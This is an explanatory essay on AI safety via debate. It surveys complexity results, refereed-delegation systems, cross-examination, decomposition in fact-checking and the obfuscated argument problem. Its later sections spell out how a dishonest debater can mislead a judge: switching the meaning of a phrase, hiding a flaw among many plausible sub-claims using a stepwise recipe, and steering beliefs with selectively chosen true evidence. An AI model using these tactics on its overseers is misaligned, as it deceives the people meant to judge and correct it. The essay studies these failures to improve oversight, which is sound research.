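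By the main theorem, the problems a judge can decide in a debate by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each question length. So if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, some debate can settle it with the judge reading very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for a question a million bits long. The number could be higher, because the upper bound depends on how much work it takes to check the debate. With a checking circuit of a trillion gates, the formula still gives only 43 bits.

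But people don't read arguments in bits. To judge one sentence of a contract, they have to read it and understand enough of the surrounding law to know what the sentence does, and the theorem doesn't count that effort. The proof also assumes again that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models can work with so little reading.

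### Will training find the winning strategy?

These theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training may not find that strategy. Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters have to learn this over a series of questions. After each debate they see only the verdict, never the right answer.

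In one example, the debaters repeatedly face the same question, which has two possible answers. The first debater, the proposer, can support either answer with either of two arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the second debater replies, but after the second argument, the judge accepts whichever answer the reply supports. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the reply supports that answer. The proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and keeps giving the wrong answer forever. If the proposer starts at random, this happens a quarter of the time.

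The second debater might help its opponent because, as Lechner and colleagues argue, a debater who cares only about the worst case has no reason to prefer one reply over another. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and every reply loses. The problem disappears if the second debater's score leaves out the rounds that no reply could have won. In real training, a model gets a reward whenever it wins, so it would have some reason to try the other reply. The example is therefore better evidence against defining good play by the worst case than against debate training.

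In another of their examples, which is harder to dismiss, two opposed debaters can get half of the questions wrong even with the corrected score, while two debaters who cooperate to learn how the judge works make at most one mistake. For some problems where cooperating debaters would make m mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times m, whereas in ordinary versions of this kind of learning, the best methods make only slightly more than k extra mistakes when k is large.

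Lechner and colleagues also question the focus on computing power. They argue that even a very advanced AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and that its advantage over people will more likely come from what it has learned about the world. If they are right, the hard case for debate may be a system that has learned from experience that something is true but can't break that knowledge down into steps for a judge.

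### Systems that already settle disputes this way

Engineers have already built systems that narrow a dispute about a computation to one step. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a client with a weak computer who asks several servers to run the same program. If the servers return different results, the client must find out which is right. A majority vote would fail if most of the servers lied, but refereed delegation gives the client the correct result as long as one server is honest.

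The state of a large program can take up many gigabytes, and a weak client can't handle 20 such states. So the servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of the states. It is practically impossible to find two different states with the same hash, so each hash acts as a commitment, meaning the server can't later claim a different state. The client uses the hashes to find the last point where the servers agreed, then carries out only the next step. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and tested it on live cloud servers.

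Similar protocols now protect large amounts of money. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, and running every transaction on it is slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup runs the transactions elsewhere and posts only a claim about the result, backed by a deposit. Anyone can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the dispute loses their deposit. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading rollups secured more than $30 billion in February 2025.

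One of the three, Arbitrum, uses a protocol called BoLD. Arbitrum's documentation page *How BoLD bisection works* describes how the parties to a dispute keep splitting their claims, first down to a block of transactions and then through two smaller sizes of step, until a single step of execution is left. A short proof then shows who is right. BoLD went live on Arbitrum's two main chains in February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025).

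The judge in such a system can be very simple. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) describes the system used by Optimism, another of the three, in which a 400-line program carries out the disputed instruction. If one party stops responding, the other wins automatically at the end of the dispute period, so the evasions that ruined OpenAI's early free debates would lose here.

The major rollups leave about a week for challenges because the honest party needs time to make its moves, and an attacker could bribe the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave those moves out. In the simplest version that Berger and colleagues analyzed, the honest party has to make N moves within T blocks, and the attacker needs (T − N + 1)/N times the honest party's budget to be sure of stopping it. At one block every 12 seconds, a week has 50,400 blocks. If the honest party needs 50 moves, the attacker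 needs about a thousand times as much money.

### Refereeing the training of a neural network

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applied refereed delegation to machine learning. A client might pay two companies to train the same model and get back two different models. The referee compares hashes to find the first training step where the companies diverged, then the first operation within that step where they diverged, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

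Hashing the model after every training step would be slow, because each hash takes around 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters on the computer used in the test. So the companies save only occasional checkpoints and rerun a stretch of training if it is disputed. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

The hardest part was getting honest companies' results to match. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1, gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two companies could follow the same instructions and end up with different models. The referee would then find a disagreement even though neither company had cheated.

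Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces every chip to use the same order. This made training a model with a billion parameters about 67 percent slower on one chip and 374 percent slower on an older one. It still takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof that the training was correct, which requires at least 10,000 times as much as the training itself. But if both companies cheat in different ways, the referee will catch one of them and accept the other's wrong model.

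### What arguments in words lack

In these systems, the program determines how the dispute splits. Every party knows which step comes next and what it depends on, so the sub-claims settle whether the parent claim is true. But in a debate about a contract or a scientific paper, Alice chooses how to split her claim, and she can leave out the part that matters.

An honest server can also find its opponent's mistake mechanically, by running the program and comparing hashes. But a debater who is right about a physics puzzle may know that the other argument leads to a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong.

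Debaters can only partly commit to a claim in ordinary language. A transcript fixes their words but not what they meant by them, as happened with the word "between" in the prime-counting debate. Cross-examining an earlier copy of the opponent is a weaker substitute for a hash, because the copy also answers in words. Honest companies needed special software to agree on a sum, so experts will probably sometimes disagree about a sentence even when they are honest.

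The judges also differ. A 400-line program gives the same verdict every time, and clever wording doesn't affect it, but a human judge can misread the final claim or be persuaded by a bad argument about it. So can a language model that imitates the human judge.

Disputes about code fall in between. When Alice traces a function on a particular input, the programming language determines what each line does, and the judge could run the line that Bob disputes. But a correct pull request must also do what the company wanted, and the judge can't check that by running a line of code.

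## What is lost when a claim is judged apart from its argument?

When a debate in natural language moves from a large claim to a smaller one, a phrase can change its meaning, so the judge rules on a different claim from the one the debaters disagreed about. A false conclusion can also rest on sub-claims that are all true, which leaves the honest debater with no false sub-claim to attack.

### One phrase with two meanings

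Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, Y. She argues:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. So Y is true.

X has two reasonable readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If Bob attacks X, Alice says she meant the true reading, and if he attacks the inference from X to Y, she says she meant the reading that implies Y. Either way, she has a claim she can defend in the next round.

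Barnes and colleagues encountered this in a physics debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble and floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces (pushes aside) more water, so water spills out of the tub.

To see how the trick works, suppose an iceberg contains 900 kilograms of ice and a 100-litre air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 900 litres both before and after the air escapes. At first, the ice takes up only 800 of those litres, and the air takes up the rest. When the air escapes and water fills the bubble, the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are below the waterline.

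| What "the iceberg" means | Displacement before and after | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air | 900 and 900 litres | No | Yes |
| Only the ice | 800 and 900 litres | Yes | No, because the ice only replaces the air |

Neither reading supports the whole argument. If Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant only the ice. If he denies that the water spills over, she says she meant the ice and the air. Bob can try to explain that she has switched meanings, but he has about forty words to convince someone who doesn't know the physics. This didn't work reliably in the team's debates. Barnes and colleagues considered volume and displacement fairly easy ideas, and expected the problem to get much worse with harder ones.

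### Why the judge can't just punish ambiguity

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" has too many readings for Bob to ask Alice which one she meant. It may or may not include the air that the iceberg displaces along with the water. It can refer to the volume below the waterline or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" can mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller force that the iceberg exerts downwards, since the surrounding air holds it up a little. These choices give up to 18 combinations, although some make little sense, and a debater can't rule out all the wrong ones in 250 characters.

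Narrowing a debate to a single claim makes ambiguity worse, because readers often work out what a phrase means from the argument around it, and much of that argument is gone. The OpenAI rules partly make up for this by letting the judge read earlier rounds. Debaters can also label a piece of text and refer back to it, which guarantees the same words but not the same meaning.

The judge should not rule against everyone who makes an ambiguous claim, because the honest debater has the same character limit and will inevitably make ambiguous claims too. A dishonest debater could then win by demanding more and more definitions.

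Barnes and Christiano had a "question-definer" tell the debaters what the original question meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and saw only the debaters' questions, not the debate, so had no reason to favour either side. However, most problems with wording come from phrases that the debaters introduce later.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what happened next

Cross-examination is the team's main answer to ambiguity. It works like this:

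1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Later, the opponent picks the statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack.
4. The opponent can do this about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

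The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes an answer.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks a copy of Alice whether the displacement includes both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling, because the ice can displace more water without the total increasing. If the copy answers "the ice and the air", Bob attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

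If Alice settles on one meaning from the start, Bob knows which step is false. If she instead gives whatever answer suits her at the time, Bob can show the judge two answers that contradict each other, and the judge can see the contradiction without understanding buoyancy.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues used a long computation to show why ordinary questions aren't always enough. Alice and Bob split the computation in half, as before, but each state is too large to write down, so Alice can only describe it. This does little harm in the first round, because only one middle state follows from the true starting state, and it must differ in at least one bit from any state that leads to Alice's false result. Bob asks her for that bit and uses her answer to choose which half to attack.

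A round or two later, the debaters have only descriptions of the start, middle and end of the part in dispute. Each half may fit a huge number of middle states, even if no state fits both. Bob can't find the error with any reasonable number of questions, because after each answer Alice can still choose a reading that survives whichever attack he makes.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since, for one bit of one state. If the copy answers consistently, its answers are as good as a written record of the entire computation. The argument also assumes that the debaters are copies of each other and share all their knowledge, so Bob can predict the answers and work out where Alice's version goes wrong. At the final step, either Alice keeps to her version and the judge sees that the step is wrong, or she changes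 a bit and Bob quotes the copy's conflicting answer.

In complexity theory, this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time, though the solutions themselves may be exponentially long. It includes PSPACE and is probably much larger. For example, a short program might describe a logic puzzle with 2^100 blanks and rules that each involve three of them. Nobody could write out a solution, but Alice can claim to have one. If it breaks a rule, Bob names the rule and asks three copies of Alice for the value of one of its blanks each. The judge then reads only those three values.

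This proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, as does the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues. It also assumes that the copies have something definite to report, but a language model may never have considered the detail in question and could make up an answer when asked.

### Evasive answers, unstable training and human debaters

A debater can also avoid committing to a claim. If Bob asks whether a claim is true, Alice's copy might answer that it is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues argue that Alice then can't use the claim later, because Bob can quote her refusal to endorse it. This seems right for claims that her argument needs. But some questions are badly framed, and an honest debater would also refuse to answer them. The team thought that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still break the method, or that a dishonest debater might use the extra questions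 to force a draw.

Letting the questioner choose from ten answers helps expose a dishonest debater, but it can also make an honest one look dishonest. If a copy gives an incriminating answer half of the time, there is only about one chance in a thousand that ten attempts all miss it. But if an honest debater words one answer in twenty badly, ten attempts give the opponent about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer to show the judge, who then has to decide whether it was a slip or a lie.

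Training could also be unstable. The dishonest debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, even though all of them may be the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves and can't agree on a move in secret. Teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time, but if they follow a rule, the other team can work it out and beat them. Barnes and colleagues believed that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium for the same reason. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching. Without one, a model might keep changing its strategy during training instead of settling on honesty.

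The immediate problem with human debaters is that nobody can save a copy of them. The team tried to work around this with backtracking. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the original statement, the debater commits to an answer, and both continue from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

The researchers also proposed, but had not yet tested, a version with teammates. Bob's teammate and Alice's teammate leave the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question Alice did. Bob's teammate then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. One commenter pointed out that a team with less than a 50 percent chance of winning should challenge immediately,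 because a blind guess is right half the time.

### True parts and a false whole

Cross-examination doesn't help if every sub-claim is clear and true but together they give the wrong impression. The opposing debater has to choose one sub-claim to attack, and will lose whichever one they choose because each is true on its own.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automated fact-checkers detect when a summary misleads by changing the order of events. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, list the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They then shuffled the events and had the model write new summaries in that order. In their example, Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and later she goes out with John. In the shuffled version, she goes out with John first, so Mike's violence looks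 like a reaction to it.

One of the fact-checkers, FActScore, splits a text into small facts and checks each one. With GPT-4o mini doing the checking, a genuine summary scored higher than a shuffled one 50.45 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the same model read each summary as a whole, the genuine one scored higher 64.23 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better at judging whole summaries. It wouldn't help much with checking facts separately, because each fact is true even in the shuffled summary.

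The order of events in the shuffled summaries is false. Zheng and colleagues' checker, which also compares the order, did over 8 percent better than the existing checkers that split texts up. Splitting failed here because the list of facts left out the relations between them. A debate needs some way to bring a missing claim like this into the dispute.

### Does a question about the whole undo the narrowing?

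Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to each round, which they called the meta-debate question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round ..." If all of Alice's sub-claims are true, Bob can dispute her answer to this question instead, and the next round is about whether those sub-claims support her conclusion.

The judge can take the sub-claims as given and evaluate only the step from them to the conclusion, without making the large judgement that narrowing was meant to avoid. In the prime-counting debate, that step is adding four and four, which the judge can do without knowing what a prime number is.

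Bob can often narrow the question further by saying what is missing. For the story about Amy, he can say that the violence came before the date, and the judge can check two scenes. Similarly, an AI research agent that reports only its most surprising statistic might write a paper in which every sentence is true. Bob can make the specific claim that the agent ran 300 tests and reported one, which the judge can check if the agent's records are available. The judge would also have to understand why the omission matters, which might take another round.

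Judging whether the parts of an argument support its conclusion is much harder when the conclusion depends on weighing evidence. Suppose Alice cites four good studies and Bob replies with three good studies that point the other way. Deciding what the seven studies show together may be about as hard as the original question. The debaters can split the problem again, but then someone must judge whether the new parts support the new whole. Splitting never removes this kind of question, though it can make each step small enough that the judge finds it obvious. This works for arithmetic and probably for a lot of code. It's less clear that it works when experts rely on a general sense of the evidence, because asking whether the parts support the whole then brings back much of the large judgement that the debate was meant to avoid.

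### Steering a judge with true evidence

Even when the verdict is right and the reasoning supports it, a debater can influence what else the judge believes by choosing which true things to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater shows that the bridge is unsafe, which is true, but it also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence that hints at this. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that neglect caused the damage, which was never debated.

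Holland and colleagues prove a more limited result about the 2023 debate protocol for uncertain judgements, where Alice's probabilities only have to be close enough to the right ones. She uses this tolerance to shift each step's probability slightly up or down, depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question.

For the most robust tasks the protocol covers, a dishonest debater can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points and still win about as often as an honest one. A single shift reveals almost no information, but each step adds an amount at least proportional to the square of the shift, so the total could become substantial after a few million steps.

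This is weaker than the bridge example suggests. The theorem concerns how much information the transcript contains, not whether a person would notice or believe it, and few debates will have millions of steps. But ordinary language gives a debater more freedom than the fourth decimal place of a probability does. A debater who can choose which of ten true facts to mention may not need many rounds to leave an impression. It is hard to influence a judge this way if they only look up a version number, and easier if they read the earlier rounds for context.

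As a partial repair, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a pattern of errors as well as to a single error. The judge averages Alice's errors over a stretch of recent steps. Honest errors mostly cancel out, so the average reveals a steady shift in one direction. By their formula, 256 steps are enough to catch a shift of 0.04 percentage points. Alice would then win at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater would still win at least 60 percent of the time. But the judge now has to check 256 steps instead of one, which loses some of the benefit of judging a single narrow claim.

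### What happens when fact-checkers split claims

Some measurements of how splitting affects accuracy come from automated fact-checking, where many systems break a text into small claims, check each one separately and combine the results. These systems have no opponent looking for the weakest claim, so the measurements cover only part of what happens in a debate.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) noted that some studies had found improvements from splitting claims and others had found declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) reported that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but made the process two to four times as expensive, because each claim required checking two to four facts.

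Some of the disagreement comes from how the systems split claims. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) compared several methods, including a fixed template that asks who, what, when, where, why and how. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that two small models got right on FEVER, a set of mostly short claims.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 88.2 | 88.7 |
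| Fixed template | 64.6 | 61.1 |
| Fixed template, then a check against the full claim | 84.5 | 78.7 |
| As many small facts as the claim contains | 87.2 | 93.3 |

The template lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 27.6 points, while a more flexible split raised it. The check against the full claim is similar to the added question in debate, because in both the model reconsiders whether the evidence supports the claim as a whole. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the template reduced accuracy, this check recovered 53.2 percent of the loss.

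Splitting a claim can also improve the reasons for a verdict while making the verdict less accurate. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.4 percent of the time without splitting. But when it accepted a claim, an automatic check found that the evidence it cited supported the claim only 29.7 percent of the time. Splitting claims with the template raised that figure to 72.5 percent but lowered accuracy to 51.4 percent. Dey and Collomosse also describe a "patchwork" error, in which separate documents support the date, the place and the person but are not about the same event.

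Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied the evidence supplied with each sub-claim. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators labelled each one true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that supported the label. The model Qwen3-14B had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.564 on the original rumours without splitting. The score rose to 0.627 when the model received the sub-claims with the correct labels and matching evidence. It fell to 0.434 when the model had to use its own labels and received all the evidence again for each sub-claim.

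The score of 0.627 matters for debate because the model had the human label for every sub-claim and still often misjudged the whole rumour. This may be partly because about a third of the sub-claims were unverified. With the sub-claims and their matching evidence but no labels, the score was 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without labels or matching evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

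Claims can also be too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a statement with several parts was left whole and accepted because the evidence supported some of those parts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the claim size a splitting method produces isn't always the size that checkers handle best. If judges in a debate are like these checkers, debaters should aim for a final claim of the size their judge handles best, which may not be the smallest possible.

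### Putting the context back

Fact-checkers have also tried rewriting small claims so that they make sense alone. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) did this with biographies written by 12 language models, with about 43 sub-claims per biography. A checker accepted 33 percent of the sub-claims in their original form and 46 percent after the researchers restored the context. Across matched pairs, about 19 percent of the verdicts changed, mostly from false to true. Almost half of the false-to-true changes involved replacing a pronoun with a name.

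The opposite change, from accepting a claim alone to rejecting it with context, was rarer, at about 3 percent, but it is the one a dishonest debater would look for. For example, the checker accepted the claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected it when the sitcom was named, and he hadn't starred in that sitcom. These percentages measure how often context changes a verdict, not how often the new verdict is correct. The checker was also a fairly old model with 7 billion parameters.

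Adding context can also cause errors. One rewritten claim about the start of a Mexican wrestler's career included another wrestler's real name, and the checker rejected it even though the original claim was true. Wanner and colleagues found that giving the checker both versions and asking only about the original claim worked better in this case.

It's hard to know in advance how much context a claim needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, and gives a case where this became clear only after the fact-check. A judge may therefore find the final claim clear and still lack context that would change the verdict. The opponent in a debate has a reason to point out such a gap, but also a reason to pretend there is one when there isn't.

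Changes of meaning may be fairly rare when nobody is trying to cause them. *VetScore* (2026) manually checked 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions and found problems with how 11 of them had been split. Five of these problems were slight changes of meaning, and correcting the splits barely affected the scores. But a debate splits claims again in every round, so even rare changes add up, and a dishonest debater would try to cause them where they matter.

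There is still no general test for whether splitting a claim preserves its truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found none in the work it covered. It also warns that a logically sound claim can mislead people, because they infer more from it than the evidence supports. According to the survey, this is less of a problem for arithmetic. VeriFin, one of the systems it describes, uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed company data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

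## What happens if neither debater can find the false sub-claim?

In a recursive debate, the opponent, not the judge, searches the argument for mistakes. The path therefore reaches a false sub-claim (condition 2) only if the opponent knows which one is false. Sometimes nobody knows, not even the debater who wrote the argument.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. The honest answer was that without friction it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, if the fluid stays at the same height and loses no energy. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was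 fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong. Any real difference had to come from friction or some other energy loss, and Bernoulli's principle assumes there is none.

Perhaps the perpetual motion argument is simple enough to persuade a judge anyway. The judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, which recursive debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem in December 2020. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is large, a few wrong steps are enough to invalidate it, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people arguing about physics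 puzzles could often create this situation in ordinary language.

### Knowing that a number has factors without knowing them

In mathematics, for example, it is possible to prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If a number p is prime and greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't show that 91 is 7 times 13.

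RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding the two primes is so hard that some encryption relies on the difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors except itself. She picks a number X and makes two sub-claims, that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor is. If he could always pick a false sub-claim, about a thousand rounds of halving would lead him to a factor, so a reliable method for picking one would also be a method for factoring the number.

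*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example in which Alice divides the possible factors of a number into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of her claims are false, and Bob may have to check every interval to find a false one. This removes the advantage of recursion, because a debater who doesn't know which step to dispute may have to expand them all.

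Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular lie would work. Bob could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is easy but factoring it is hard, so his failure to find a factor is hardly evidence of anything. If his proof had a mistake, Alice should have been able to find it, and her failure to find one is evidence for Bob. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about subjects where the judge can't see such a difference between the two arguments.

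### A recipe for hiding a mistake from everyone

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for building obfuscated arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim is substantial enough to support your answer if people accept it, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
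4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this for the claims you now have to defend.

After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or it has so many false assumptions available that it can easily support the false answer.

The method is easiest to follow in formal logic. Let F be a false statement that Alice wants to defend. She picks a statement A that neither debater can check, for example that a certain digit of pi, too far along for anyone to compute, is even. She then makes two claims:

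- **1:** A is true.
- **2:** A implies F.

In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true and claim 1 is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which.

Alice now supports each claim with two more, using statements B and C about other digits:

- **1.1:** B implies A.
- **1.2:** If B implies A, then A is true.
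- **2.1:** C implies that A implies F.
- **2.2:** If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

In the top row, A is false and B is true. Claim 1.1 is false because a true statement can't imply a false one. Claim 1.2 is true because its "if" part is false. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 are both true because a false A implies anything, including F. Each row has a one in four chance of describing the real digits, so each claim is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can split the claims again to get eight, then sixteen, and exactly one will still be false.

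Cross-examination doesn't help Bob here because it exposes debaters who change their answers, and Alice has no need to change hers. Her saved copies can't find the mistake either.

The recipe requires sub-claims that sound relevant because a judge would probably be suspicious of an argument about digits of pi. It is less certain that someone can find suitable sub-claims for any question they choose.

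### The odds of finding one flaw by guessing

If an argument has one flaw and Bob chooses blindly between two branches in each round, he has a 50 percent chance of picking the branch that contains the flaw. Over ten rounds, he finds it in an average of one in 1,024 debates. In the other 1,023, he leads the judge to a true claim.

Repeating the debate improves these odds slowly. Bob would need about 2,400 debates to have a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once. The judge would do less work by checking all 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree.

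Deducting points for each choice makes things worse for Bob. At 0.05 points per choice, ten blind guesses lose him half a point and almost always end in a loss. He would do better to stop guessing, even though he is right about the original question.

Bob's chances improve if the argument has more flaws. The table assumes ten rounds, two branches per round and at most one flaw in each of the 1,024 claims at the bottom.

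| False claims at the bottom | Chance that blind choices lead to one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6.3% |
| 512 | 50% |

Barnes and colleagues use a counting problem to show how a liar can keep the number of flaws small. Suppose Alice and Bob must say how many of a million records contain an error, and both know the answer is 5,000. They can count errors exactly in stretches of up to about a thousand records, but they have only a rule of thumb for longer ones.

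Alice claims there are 5,008 errors. The rule of thumb gives 2,500 for each half, so she adds four to each and claims 2,504. Bob knows the sum is too high, but he can't tell which number is too high, so he picks one at random. Alice then splits that half the same way. As the stretches get shorter, her claims are too high by about four, then two, then one.

After ten halvings, there are 1,024 stretches, and Alice's eight extra errors fall in at most eight of them. If the rule of thumb is accurate enough, her number for the last stretch is right more than 99 percent of the time. That stretch is short enough for Bob to count the errors himself, and he finds nothing wrong.

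Each blind choice rules out about half of the flaws, so an argument with k flaws has about one left after log₂(k) choices, or about three rounds for eight flaws. If the debate runs much longer, the honest debater probably won't find any. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random choices would have a good chance of exposing it if it were false. The argument has to be small enough for a search to find one flaw, or so robust that it fails only if it contains many flaws. Li and colleagues later proved that no protocol can avoid this kind of search if its only access to human judgements is through queries.

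### How solid is the evidence from the physics debates?

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments could be constructed for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that these were indistinguishable from honest ones. They published trees of sub-claims for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except by looking at every claim. At every early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

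This was a judgement by people who knew the problems well, but Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had come up with several arguments, looked them over and decided that someone could get good at making them with practice. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had checked systematically.

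The difficulty probably also depends on the subject. Barnes said a physicist might find some arguments about mechanics fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments that follow the mechanics. There would be no such warning in quantum physics, which Barnes didn't know.

Barnes expressed more doubt in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), saying that the recipe might not work for every false claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had made a similar point about the recipe. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of a mistake over many claims, which is easy with the factors of a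 number but may often be hard in other cases.

Later experiments haven't settled the question. Irving replied to Barnes that the experiments were too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. People may also be bad at this strategy and AI systems better at it, in which case experiments with human debaters would understate the danger.

An argument can also become obfuscated without anyone planning it. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but a reviewer will struggle to find them, and the person who wrote it probably doesn't know where they are either.

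### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge could deal with obfuscated arguments easily if they had some distinctive feature. Barnes and Christiano looked for one and didn't find it.

An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater really reached the answer, but the same can be true of an honest argument, so this mismatch isn't a reliable sign of obfuscation. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and intuitions that come from long experience. A judge without that experience won't accept the shortcuts, so the expert has to justify them or build a longer argument without them, and the result may look nothing like the expert's own thinking.

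An argument's length doesn't show whether it is honest either. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of honest arguments for some of the physics questions. Two of these already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. For a puzzle about three icebergs, an honest tree had more than 20 claims and had reached the bottom in only one branch. If the judge had ruled on one of those claims, the honest debater would probably have lost and would have had to restructure that part of the argument. These honest arguments were also fairly conjunctive, meaning that many claims all had to be true.

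A dishonest debater can therefore say that a long, correct argument must be wrong somewhere but that they can't tell where, just as an honest debater would say of a flawed one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably contains a mistake.

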